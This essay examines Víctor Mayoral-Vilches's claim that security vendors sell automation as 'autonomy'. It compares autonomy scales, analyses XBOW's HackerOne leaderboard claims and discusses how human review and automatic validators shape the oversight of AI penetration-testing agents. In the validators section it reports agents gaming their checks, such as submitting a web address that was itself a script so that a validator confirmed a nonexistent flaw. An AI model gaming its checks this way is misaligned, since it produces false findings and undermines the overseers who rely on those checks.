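# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on automation and autonomy in cybersecurity AI

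## What does Mayoral-Vilches argue, and what do the terms mean?

Cybersecurity companies sell a growing number of tools that use artificial intelligence to search computer systems for weaknesses, and some of them advertise these tools as "autonomous". The roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, in *Cybersecurity AI* (June 2025), objected to that word. He borrows a distinction from robotics, between automation and autonomy, and holds that the security industry sells automation under the name of autonomy. The argument runs in four steps:

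1. Automation and autonomy differ in kind. An automated system carries out tasks that its designers laid down in advance, while an autonomous one adapts to situations they never programmed for.
2. Vendors blur this difference when they brand automated products as "autonomous AI".
3. The best tools of mid-2025 still depend on people, who review the findings, deal with unusual cases and make the strategic decisions.
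4. A buyer who believes the label may cut human oversight of a tool that still needs it, and so create new weaknesses.

This is a position paper, and Mayoral-Vilches ran no experiment for it. He argues from definitions, his own earlier results, and what vendors have published about their products. His main example is XBOW, a company whose AI tool had just topped a leaderboard for finding vulnerabilities. He gives the least support for the last step of his argument, the warning that security teams will reduce their checks when a product is called autonomous. He cites essays by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the gap between what people expect of a machine and what it can do, and he mentions "spectacular failures" in robotics without describing one. He doesn't identify a security team that reduced its checks for this reason. The warning is plausible, but it's a prediction about how buyers will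 behave.

### Penetration tests, bug bounties and agents

In a penetration test, a system's owner authorises someone to try to break in, within agreed limits, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. A bug bounty is a programme that invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for payment. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run many of these programmes for companies.

Somebody then has to sort the reports, a job the industry calls triage. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) give a median triage time of about 9.7 days. The paper introduced CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework for building AI security tools. In one exercise, people who were not security professionals used CAI for a week to look for flaws in real bug bounty programmes and produced six findings. Four went to HackerOne, which marked two as duplicates, one as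 informative and one as rejected. The paper still counts all six as valid vulnerabilities. A list of findings is worth little until someone has checked it, and much of the dispute over autonomy is about who does the checking.

These tools are AI agents. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, a condensed conference version of the CAI paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about its goals and acts on them. In practice, an agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, running in a loop with other software. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as running a standard network tool. The software carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop stops when the agent has nothing left to do or a person interrupts it.

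A traditional vulnerability scanner has no such loop. It crawls a website, compares each page with a library of signatures (patterns left by known flaws), and flags every match. Suppose an online shop has written its own discount voucher system. The scanner will probably miss a mistake in that system's rules, because no other company uses the same code and the mistake is unlikely to match a signature. An agent can identify the voucher page as promising, write a test for that page alone, and interpret the result. If the test fails, it can try a different idea. Mayoral-Vilches draws the same contrast in general terms and compares the agent's way of working to a human hacker's.

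### Automation and autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches uses "automation" to mean "systems that execute predefined tasks without human intervention". His example is an assembly-line robot that makes the same weld thousands of times with perfect precision. The robot is predictable and stays within strict limits. He calls this good engineering, but not intelligence.

The robot works without human help, which this definition treats as part of automation, though in everyday speech it might be enough to call the robot autonomous. Autonomy also requires what Mayoral-Vilches calls adaptive behaviour, which means the system has to perceive its surroundings, reason about what it doesn't know, and change its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never explicitly programmed it to handle.

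Mayoral-Vilches argues that automation can handle complexity too, so he rejects the test that counts a machine as autonomous if it copes with an unstructured environment. A city street is unstructured in this sense, while a factory floor is structured because engineers decide where everything goes. The signature scanner illustrates his point, although he doesn't use it for this purpose. It follows the same procedure on an enormous variety of websites, none of which its makers arranged. The procedure stays fixed in complicated surroundings, where its limits are easier to reach. In security, opponents look for those limits on purpose, which is why he thinks the distinction matters more there than on a production line.

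*CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to using the framework, repeats these definitions as teaching material. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) had already objected that many vendors were promoting network automation as "cyber autonomy", at a time when some products consisted of hard-coded scripts that ran when triggered. That objection is harder to make against an agent that writes its own tests than against such scripts.

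The June 2025 paper first calls the leap from automation to autonomy "qualitative", but its conclusion describes "a continuum" with no binary switch. Both can be true if the abilities differ in kind and real products combine them in different proportions. In that case, it makes little sense to ask only whether a product is autonomous, and a buyer would want to know which parts of the work it can adapt to and how well.

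### Do language-model agents already adapt?

The new agents seem at least partly autonomous by the definition just given. Mayoral-Vilches writes that they reason about their approach and adjust their strategies as they go, without a step-by-step script for each possibility, which is very close to his account of autonomy. Yet he describes XBOW and CAI, his two most advanced examples, as "impressive automation with strategic human oversight, not true autonomy".

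One could defend the verdict by arguing that the agents' adaptation is shallow. Mayoral-Vilches hints at this when he says that autonomy involves choices based on understanding and "not just pattern matching", but he offers no test to distinguish the two. The CAI experiments make the argument more concrete. On the training platform Hack The Box, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the first person to solve each exercise. CAI was faster on 15 of 18 small, self-contained puzzles. It was faster on only one of 11 "machines", simulated computers that an attacker has to take over in several stages, and some of the exercises required human feedback. So the agent adapted well on short tasks but less well on long ones.

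That evidence is now dated, however, because the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. A year later, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models were rapidly saturating the benchmarks. An argument against autonomy based on how poorly models adapt gets weaker with each new generation.

The 2026 paper defines autonomy by who makes the decisions, so adapting to results is no longer enough. In a footnote, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues treat autonomy as a property of a whole system with "delegated decision-making capability", which a developer can't obtain by "swapping in an LLM" (a large language model). The main text describes CAI agents as adapting to results "without human intervention", but still concludes that true autonomy remains out of scope in real-world incident response, the work of dealing with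 an attack under way.

This is closer to how others use the word. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts automated detection tools with autonomous systems that "can act without human tasking", and notes that experts disagree about how much autonomy such systems should have. The phrase "impressive automation" also makes more sense with this change, since people reviewed or supervised the work of both XBOW and CAI.

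Defining autonomy as delegation alone would create a difficulty for the original warning. Delegation is partly up to the customer, and an organisation can hand decisions to a poor tool as easily as to a good one. Under that definition, a buyer who dismissed the human reviewers would make the tool autonomous, and the label would be correct. The warning only holds if "autonomous" also implies that the tool can cope alone. A workable definition probably requires both that the system adapts well enough to make the decisions safely and that its owner has handed them over. Mayoral-Vilches never quite puts it this way, but this definition fits most of what he says.

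### The author's position

Mayoral-Vilches has helped build these tools. He co-authored PentestGPT, a 2023 system in which a language model plans a penetration test and a person carries out the commands, and he is the lead author of CAI. His speaker profile on Sessionize, *Víctor Mayoral Vilches*, lists him as founder and chief scientist of Alias Robotics, with a doctorate in robot cybersecurity from the University of Klagenfurt.

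He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Alias Robotics, based in Vitoria-Gasteiz, Spain, offers CAI free for research. The product page, Alias Robotics' *CAI*, lists a paid edition with a commercial licence and features at least six months ahead of the free one. In the June 2025 paper, he worries about overpromising by better-funded companies, including XBOW, which had raised $75 million, and Horizon3.ai, which was raising $100 million. In a blog post for prospective customers, Alias Robotics' *XBOW vs CAI*, the company says the two products do not compete on features, but gives reasons a security team might prefer CAI.

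The paper acknowledges part-funding from the European Innovation Council, an EU body that backs young technology companies, through a project called RIS. The European Innovation Council puts the EU contribution at €2,499,875 out of a budget of about €3.57 million. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the grant supports a "robot immune system", a security product that Alias Robotics installs on robots. The grant was not for an independent study of vendors' claims.

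None of this makes the argument wrong. Anyone can check the definitions, and the facts about XBOW come mostly from XBOW. Mayoral-Vilches also applies the standard to his own product, which he calls "semi-autonomous". His company, Alias Robotics, has been less careful. Its blog post closes by inviting readers to see what "in-house, autonomous security" looks like in practice, in reference to something customers can already buy. On the European Innovation Council's page, the company describes its next stage as "fully autonomous AI-driven cybersecurity operations", though this is an ambition rather than a claim about its current product. Disclosure is also patchy. The *Superintelligence* paper declares no competing interests, although 15 of its 17 authors work at Alias Robotics and its main subject is the tools they build.

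### The 2028 prediction

In April 2025, two months before he criticised talk of autonomy, Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote the CAI paper, whose abstract begins: "By 2028 most cybersecurity actions will be autonomous, with humans teleoperating." Later in the paper, he and his colleagues call fully autonomous cybersecurity systems "premature" and say that effective security work still requires human teleoperation.

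The CAI paper seems to use "teleoperation" more loosely than is common in robotics. There, the word usually means that a person steers a machine from a distance, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot. A machine controlled that way is not acting autonomously, so the prediction is odd if taken literally. In the looser sense, the agent runs through its steps unprompted while a person watches and can interrupt from the keyboard at any point to give guidance. During the Hack The Box trial, a single researcher monitored several agents at once, each in its own window. The researcher was in charge of the operation but did not choose the individual commands.

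If that is right, the April prediction and the June criticism mostly don't conflict, because the prediction is about individual actions in 2028 and the criticism is about whole systems in 2025. An agent might take thousands of small steps without asking anyone while a person still sets its goals and decides what to do about its findings. "Supervising" would have described that person's role better than "teleoperating".

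The wording is harder to excuse. The April paper says that CAI provides "full automation" in a table caption and credits the same class of tool with "full autonomy" in the text, as though the terms were interchangeable. Mayoral-Vilches later criticised other vendors for this confusion. The prediction is also difficult to score, since the paper doesn't say what counts as an action or how to measure the share that is autonomous. A companion forecast, that AI-powered testing tools will outnumber human penetration testers by 2028, is easier to check but has little bearing on autonomy, since a company could own ten such tools and supervise every one closely.

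The conference version repeated both forecasts in 2026, but Mayoral-Vilches's later writing is stricter about the word "autonomous". *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a July paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, uses "automated" instead because the leading agents are only partly autonomous and work with humans in the loop. He still wants agents to run security continuously, at a speed no human team could match. By "agent-operated" he means that people supervise the agents. He places current defensive agents at Levels 3 to 4 of the six-level scale from his June 2025 paper.

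## What are the six levels, and how is a tool placed on them?

The six-level scale ranks security tools by how much of the work they can do without a person. Mayoral-Vilches divides that work into four phases: planning how to test or secure a system, scanning it for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and applying countermeasures to mitigate them. In his table, a tick means tools at that level can carry out the phase autonomously.

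| Level | Name | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | × | × | × | × | Impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual | × | × | × | × | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | ✓ | × | × | × | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | × | AutoPT, Vulnbot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Aspirational |

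At Level 0, a security professional works without computational tools. Even a terminal or a text editor counts as a tool, so Mayoral-Vilches thinks the level is practically empty. At Level 1, the professional uses software such as Metasploit (a collection of ready-made attacks) or Nmap (which maps the machines on a network). These programs execute commands but don't suggest what to do next.

Level 2 adds a language model that proposes attack strategies and writes code, while a person carries out every action. At Level 3, the AI can run a complete attack by itself in well-defined scenarios, but people still handle unusual cases, check the findings and work out the fixes. Level 4 tools aim to cover the whole assessment with as little human intervention as possible, though still under oversight. A Level 5 system would handle every security task in all conditions without human intervention. Mayoral-Vilches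 says no such system exists, and that ethical, legal and strategic complications may keep it theoretical.

### What the ticks leave out

The six rows contain four patterns. Levels 0 and 1 have the same crosses, and Levels 4 and 5 have the same ticks, so a reader needs the written descriptions to tell them apart. In those descriptions, moving from Level 4 to Level 5 means both that people stop intervening and that the system works in all conditions, so a tool that needed no help on one kind of website but was useless elsewhere would fit neither level.

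It's unclear whether CAI should have a tick in the "mitigate" column. Mayoral-Vilches defines mitigation as applying countermeasures, but his description of Level 4 has CAI "suggesting mitigations". A little later he writes that CAI can perform mitigation autonomously. Making a repair is riskier than suggesting one, because installing a software update can break whatever depends on the old version. In *Cyber Autonomy*, Ryan Ko of the University of Queensland gives the extreme case of a nuclear power plant, whose operators shouldn't abruptly shut down its software to patch it. If suggestions don't count as mitigation, CAI belongs at Level 3 with AutoPT and Vulnbot, and Level 4 has no example. If they do count, the step up from Level 3 is small, since a model that can exploit a flaw can probably propose a repair.

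Ko also describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in 2016 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams entered machines that attacked one another and found and repaired software flaws without human intervention. These machines arguably earn all four ticks in the table, though they competed nine years before Mayoral-Vilches drew up the scale. They worked inside a closed competition, which the table can't show because it has no column for the conditions in which a tool works.

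The scale also has no column for checking and reporting findings, where people do much of their remaining work. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, a September 2026 paper that uses the scale, includes both reporting and repair verification in its description of Level 5. The addition is sensible, but it goes beyond the four phases in the original.

### How the scale changed

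In April 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first ranked tools on a scale from Level 1 to Level 4. They placed only CAI at Level 4 and credited it with full automation. Two months later, Mayoral-Vilches added a level at each end of the scale. CAI stayed at Level 4 and kept its four ticks, but it was no longer at the top, and he called it "semi-autonomous". He and his colleagues had already written in April that tools at Level 4 kept human oversight, so the June version corrected the description without reporting any change in the tool.

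*CAI Fluency*, the guide to the framework, followed in August 2025 and was revised in October. It reproduces the June table, but its opening chapter renames the levels in the style of the car industry's standard: No Automation, Assistance, Partial Automation, Conditional Automation, High Automation and Full Autonomy. The new descriptions don't match the table. Level 0 now covers manual work with "conventional tools", which seems to include Metasploit, the table's example of Level 1. At Level 2, the AI can scan for vulnerabilities under supervision, although the table has a cross for scanning at that level.

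A later chapter uses the June names again. The guide is also inconsistent about its own product, CAI. A diagram lists a "CAI autonomous system" under Levels 4 to 5, but the later chapter calls CAI semi-autonomous, with Level 4 as its aim.

The April paper also claimed to present "the first classification of autonomy levels in cybersecurity". Ko had proposed four phases of maturity in 2020:

1. Tools combine data from many sources so that users can see what is happening on their systems.
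2. Tools respond to simple situations by following pre-programmed rules.
3. Tools take over operational work, such as finding problems in real time, and keep track of the organisation's structure and policies.
4. A user states a strategy in plain language and the system carries it out, which Ko expected to require artificial general intelligence.

The claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated. A narrower version might be true, because Ko graded the security industry's progress towards systems that defend themselves, while the April table sorts individual tools by the stages of an attack. Ko and Mayoral-Vilches also disagree about the top of the scale. Ko writes that autonomy "is not full automation" and describes it as a partnership in which people contribute strategy, whereas Mayoral-Vilches allows no human intervention at Level 5.

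### Veto points and required clicks

Near the end of the June paper, Mayoral-Vilches adds two rules about people that can change a tool's rating regardless of its ticks. Under the veto rule, a system can't be at Level 5 if it has any veto point, a step where a person can stop or reject what the system does or reports. This applies even if the review happens later, while the system does other work. He reasons that a person who can reject a result helps determine it, and is therefore a working part of the system.

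Under the click rule, a system is at Level 3 at most if it can't proceed until a person acts, such as by approving a step. The idea comes from control theory. A required click breaks the agent's feedback loop because the system has to wait for outside input.

CAI shows how the rules differ. Its users can interrupt an agent, but the agent doesn't wait for them to do so. This veto point rules out Level 5 but is compatible with Level 4. If the same agent had to ask permission before each exploit, it would drop to Level 3, even though it would keep all four ticks.

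It's less clear how to rate an agent that tests without interruption but needs a person to approve its finished report. The click rule seems to apply because the approval is required. But the reason for the rule was that a click breaks the loop in which the agent scans and exploits, and a click at the end doesn't. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) places current systems at Levels 3 to 4 while noting that they need human review before submission. On that reading, a final approval doesn't cap a system at Level 3.

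The veto rule is also very strict. An emergency stop button is a veto point, so a system that has one can't be Level 5, however capable it is. Mayoral-Vilches might accept this, since he doubts that Level 5 will ever be practical. But a buyer can learn almost nothing about what a tool can do from knowing that it is below Level 5.

### What the car standard asks

Mayoral-Vilches says he adapted his scale partly from SAE J3016, and he compares most of his levels to a car. The two scales share level numbers, but they are less alike than that implies. In J3016, SAE International (2021) sorts driving systems by the roles of the person and the machine. The standard covers the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, controlling speed and reacting to the road, but not decisions about where and when to travel. The classification depends heavily on the "fallback", the response when the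 system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

At SAE Levels 1 and 2, the driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its intended conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback within those conditions, so the user doesn't need to supervise it or be ready to take over. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but works without the limit on conditions.

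iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* excerpts an equivalent edition published with ISO, the international standards body. Its example of Level 4 is a driverless vehicle that works only in a city centre. When the vehicle develops a fault, it turns on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and summons help. A car that could do this only when a clear shoulder was available would remain at Level 3.

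Mayoral-Vilches writes that his Level 4 tools "still require human oversight", like SAE Level 4 cars that work only in specific domains. But a limited domain is different from a need for oversight. Nobody has to watch an SAE Level 4 car within its domain, and even at SAE Level 3 the person only has to be ready to take over, not supervise continuously. CAI has a human supervisor "overseeing the AI's choices", which is closer to SAE Level 2.

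His own Level 2 is also a poor match for Level 2 in driving. A Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and decides how to respond. PentestGPT works out the steps, and the person carries them out.

The car standard, J3016, is therefore stricter than Mayoral-Vilches about the tools he places at Level 4. It is less strict at the top level, since a passenger in a Level 5 car can still ask the system to disengage, and someone else may have chosen the destination. According to SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022), J3016 also deprecates the term "autonomous", which he uses for his top level.

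Applying the fallback test to security would take some work. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), a developer who calls a feature Level 4 promises that it will reliably bring the car to a safe state, which Level 3 doesn't promise. An observer can't tell the level by watching the car, because SAE assigns levels by the system's design and the instructions given to the user. The center also warns against defining the safe state as whatever state the system reaches, because a car that simply stopped in traffic would then qualify for Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear.

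A hacking agent has the same problem, because if it merely stops, it may leave a server down or an attack half-finished. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the SAE levels to business computing, uses rollback to a stable state as the equivalent of a car parking safely. For a penetration test, that might mean stopping the attack, undoing any changes and alerting the owner.

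### One agent, several ratings

Suppose a bus company uses an agent to test its ticketing website overnight. The agent plans the test, scans the site and exploits the weaknesses it finds, within a scope the company has set. It writes a report on each weakness with a suggested fix, and an employee must approve each report before it goes to the developers.

The agent easily earns the first three ticks in the phase table. It reaches Level 4 if suggesting a fix counts as mitigation, but stays at Level 3 if mitigation requires applying the fix.

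The veto rule excludes Level 5, because the employee can reject a report. Read literally, the click rule limits the agent to Level 3, because approval is compulsory. However, the paper's treatment of CAI supports a rating of 4.

By analogy with SAE J3016, the approvals may not affect the agent's level at all. The level would depend on what happens if the agent crashes the ticketing site at three in the morning. If an employee has to be on call to take over, the agent is at Level 3. If it can reliably stop, restore the site and raise the alarm by itself, it is at Level 4. It can't reach Level 5, because the company has limited its scope. This assumes that the agent's task is to carry out the test. If the task is to deliver correct findings, the employee who removes the false ones is doing part of it every night, and the agent is at Level 2 at most.

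These ratings of one agent on one website range from 2 to 4. The SAE question is probably the most useful to the bus company, because its answer determines whether anyone needs to be awake. Neither the phase table nor the rules about people would lead the company to ask it.

### Scales based on the user's role

Other researchers grade autonomy directly by what is left for the person to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set out five levels, each named after the user's role:

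1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

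The bus company's agent is at Level 4 here, because the employee is an approver. If the company abolished the approvals and kept only the logs and the off-switch, the agent would move to Level 5. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so an agent's level doesn't depend on how capable it is. This avoids Mayoral-Vilches's difficulty with stop buttons. But a high level on this scale isn't evidence that the agent should have that much freedom.

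The same level number can mean different things on different scales, even within security. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) grades defenders' tools from Level 0 to Level 4 and places a tool that waits for an analyst's approval at Level 2. With an employee approving its actions, the bus company's agent would therefore be at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but at about Level 2 on the defenders' scale.

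Grading by the user's role is convenient for setting rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five levels from operator to observer and automatically classes any Level 5 agent as high risk. An organisation can apply that rule by checking who approves which actions, without first assessing how capable the agent is.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, which Mayoral-Vilches's scale lacks. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This makes the level depend on capability, which fits poorly with their view that autonomy is a separate design choice. The bus company's agent might pass alone and score Level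 5 on this test, even though the company's own rules kept it at Level 4. That gap would suggest to the company that the approvals were no longer needed to reach the chosen success rate.

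## Was XBOW fully autonomous, and what harm could the label do?

In June 2025, XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its AI penetration tester had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. The company called the tool "fully autonomous" and wrote that it "requires no human input". Later in the post, the company said that its security team had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches built much of his case on the discrepancy between these statements.

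### What the leaderboard measured

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Some went to bug bounty programmes and others to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually don't pay for them. The company listed the status of 1,044:

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw |
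| New | 33 | The owner had not yet dealt with the report |
| Pending | 125 | The owner was still reviewing the report |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw no need to act |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or outside the rules |

Programme owners had therefore accepted 433 reports, about four in ten, and had not decided on another 158. XBOW also wrote that owners had confirmed "every submission", which its own figures contradict.

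The other reports weren't all mistakes. A duplicate report can describe a real flaw, and XBOW says many of the "informative" reports concerned flaws the programme had excluded, such as those in third-party software. A commenter in *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, an online discussion, counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones at Walt Disney, but 3 out of 43 at AT&T. If those counts are right, the tool's success rate depended heavily on whose website it was testing and which reports the owner would accept.

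According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards* guide, the ranking was based on reputation points, not earnings. Under HackerOne's *Reputation* guide as of early 2026, a researcher earns 7 points for a report the owner accepts and none for one marked informative. The researcher loses 5 points for a report marked not applicable, unless they withdraw it first. XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of their 36 not-applicable reports. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. If similar rules applied in 2025, a researcher with many modest reports could outrank one with a few lucrative ones.

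XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the tool had earned less than it cost to run. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that tools of this kind excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. Still, over 90 days, programme owners rated 296 of XBOW's 885 findings as high or critical severity. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that by August the tool had also taken first place worldwide for the second quarter.

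### Where people were involved

People helped before each test began. XBOW used language models and "some manual curation" to work out what each programme allowed, then ranked the possible targets with a scoring system. Even so, one programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't permit "automatic scanners". De Moor told CyberScoop that a person chooses the target and may supply extra information such as login details, and the tool then runs by itself. If a task took more than 100 attempts, he said, engineers would probably need to adjust the system. The security team reviewed the findings afterwards.

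Mayoral-Vilches adds that people wrote the prompts, built and connected the attack tools, and guided the AI's decision-making logic. He concludes that "humans + AI together" achieved the result.

The appeal to human design is the weakest part of this argument. People design every machine, so if design counted against autonomy, even the hypothetical Level 5 system wouldn't be autonomous. A tool can also follow prompts that people wrote and still adapt in the way Mayoral-Vilches's definition requires.

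It is harder to say whether an autonomous agent must choose its own target. The car standard leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, so by analogy an agent could be autonomous even if someone else picked its target. But XBOW was competing against bug bounty hunters, who have to decide where to look. The engineers' adjustments also count against the claim of full autonomy, since a tool that needs retuning when it gets stuck isn't handling that situation on its own.

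XBOW says that the findings were "fully automated" and that its team did the final review to comply with HackerOne's policy. Mayoral-Vilches quotes this explanation but gives his own reason for the review, which is that people had to filter out mistakes and ensure quality. Prins had set out HackerOne's rules for AI tools in *Welcome, Hackbots* when XBOW was still 11th in the US. The tools must not operate fully autonomously "yet", and human experts must investigate and confirm every finding before submitting it. Because this rule applies to accurate and inaccurate tools alike, XBOW's compliance does not show whether its findings needed checking.

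The leaderboard can't show that XBOW was fully autonomous either, because HackerOne's customers only saw reports that had passed the review. XBOW's post doesn't give the number of findings the reviewers rejected. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. If that rate describes the findings before review and a tenth of them were false, the reviewers would have had to discard about 118 to leave 1,060 real ones. If the rate was near zero, they would have had almost nothing to discard. In either case, they could still veto a report, which would rule out Level 5.

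Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that XBOW's workflow is "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is probably the fairest description. XBOW seems to have carried out individual attacks by itself, but the operation that topped the leaderboard required human input at the start and the end.

### How validators work

XBOW placed automatic checks, which it calls validators, between the agent and the human reviewers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at the company, explained why at the Black Hat security conference in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025). He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, it will probably flag the one who is ill, along with about 100 who are healthy, so a positive result has only about a 1% chance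 of being correct. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a language model that only judges whether each suspected flaw is real will raise mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate.

XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with a validator written in ordinary code. One common flaw, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. To prove it has found this flaw, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens the address in an automated browser and checks that the script runs on the target's site. For flaws that expose private data, testers can hide a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have reached the private data, because it could hardly have guessed the string.

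The agents sometimes cheated. In one case, the validator didn't check what type of address it had received, and the agent submitted an address that was itself a script, which ran even though the target had no flaw. Dolan-Gavitt could fix mistakes like that one, but other limits of validators are harder to remove. Some home storage products deliberately let users read any file, so a validator may report an intended feature as a flaw. Mistakes in a company's business rules are also hard to check for automatically, though a person can search for some of them by planting strings.

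Mayoral-Vilches calls validators "scripted unit tests not strategic reasoning", which reduce false positives but can't settle novel cases. Dolan-Gavitt would probably accept most of that description, since he chose simple code because he didn't trust the model's judgement, but they draw different conclusions from it. Mayoral-Vilches treats validators as a sign that creators or users are closely monitoring these tools, but a validator is software that reduces the human role, since every false report it removes is one fewer for a person to check. His argument is stronger for novel cases, because someone still has to decide those that no validator can.

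He also supports his point about false positives with a line he attributes to "one analysis of XBOW's performance". The line comes from XBOW's own post, where it refers to vulnerability scanning tools in general.

### The complaint about redacted logs

Mayoral-Vilches objects that the public accounts of these attacks leave out the raw attack code and the agent's reasoning. He wants vendors to publish complete logs that others can reproduce, including the validators' results, and gives his own company's CAI as an example.

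The complaint was only partly fair to XBOW. In mid-2025 its website, *Boosting offensive security with AI*, offered records of the tool solving practice exercises, including its unedited reasoning and command outputs, but the company withheld its prompts as proprietary. Records of attacks on real websites are more sensitive because they could help criminals until the owner fixes the flaw. In February 2026, XBOW (2026) did publish parts of an agent's reasoning as it found a way to read other users' addresses in Spree, a software package for online shops.

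Complete logs of successful attacks would let outsiders see how much the agent had worked out for itself. To show how often it had been wrong, XBOW would also have to publish the findings that its validators and reviewers rejected.

### What XBOW says in late 2026

As of December 2026, XBOW still advertises "fully autonomous attacks" on its product page. The customer decides what the tool may test, how far an attack may go and when it may run, and can pause it at any time. Human approval of the first run is optional. The company promises that findings are "reviewed before you see them", but doesn't say whether people or software review them.

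Software may have replaced some human approvals. In 2025, the tool needed a human operator's approval to extract data from a database it had broken into. The 2026 page describes an automatic "safety judge" that reviews every action beforehand, but it doesn't make clear whether extracting data still requires a person's approval.

XBOW describes a larger human role in its customer guide, *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, which classes the product as "AI-driven pentesting with human oversight". People help set the limits, review the results and handle the more complex cases. XBOW rejects human approval at every step, which it argues can become a liability when attackers' AI operates without it.

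In *AI for Pentesting*, Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, acknowledges that language models by themselves are weak at planning, strategy and validation, whichever model one uses (Ziegler, 2026). XBOW compensates with software that coordinates many short-lived agents, and it doesn't count part of a target as covered until at least four of them have examined it. In a defence of its claims, XBOW (2026) says they apply to penetration tests with a set scope, not full attacks that spread through a network and steal data.

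These descriptions are compatible if "fully autonomous" refers only to the attack. A buyer would have to read several pages to discover that the term has this narrower meaning. XBOW (2026) lists "lack of clarity on level of autonomy" as a warning sign in its own advice on choosing a supplier.

### From the label to a security failure

The harm Mayoral-Vilches warns of would occur only if buyers believed the label and cut their oversight because of it, and the tool then failed at something a human overseer would have caught. The XBOW case shows that a vendor overstated its tool's independence, but the paper includes no security incident of this kind.

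Mayoral-Vilches quotes an unnamed security researcher who thinks the label could mislead buyers. Some buyers clearly aren't misled. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity, which uses XBOW in tests for its own clients, keeps every engagement "human-led", and its testers investigate leads that the AI couldn't confirm. But this company employs experts and sells their supervision. A business without security staff is more likely to take the label literally, and XBOW has been courting such businesses. In *From HackerOne’s leaderboard to the NYSE Floor*, Waisman (2025) wrote about companies that lack a security team and promised that anyone could start a test in minutes: "You define the scope; XBOW does the rest."

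There is better evidence that people neglect to check what an AI produces. Bugcrowd now reviews any account that sends ten or more invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if the reports came from automated or AI tools and the sender hadn't checked them enough. Bugcrowd would hardly need this rule if it weren't receiving such reports. But the rule isn't evidence that a label caused the lack of checking. The senders may know that their tools make mistakes and submit the reports anyway, since they lose almost nothing by sending a bad report, while someone else has to spend time reading it.

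Bug bounty platforms have also been able to limit the damage. According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), the number of reports in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier, but the proportion of useful ones was improving. HackerOne had introduced identity checks, used agents to close clear-cut reports and added human reviewers.

A much more serious failure of supervision occurred in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and Uber hadn't designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Mayoral-Vilches fears much the same sequence, in which a person stops watching and the machine then encounters a situation its designers hadn't planned for. But Uber employed the driver because the car needed watching. If people can lose concentration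 even in that job, more accurate labels may not prevent it.

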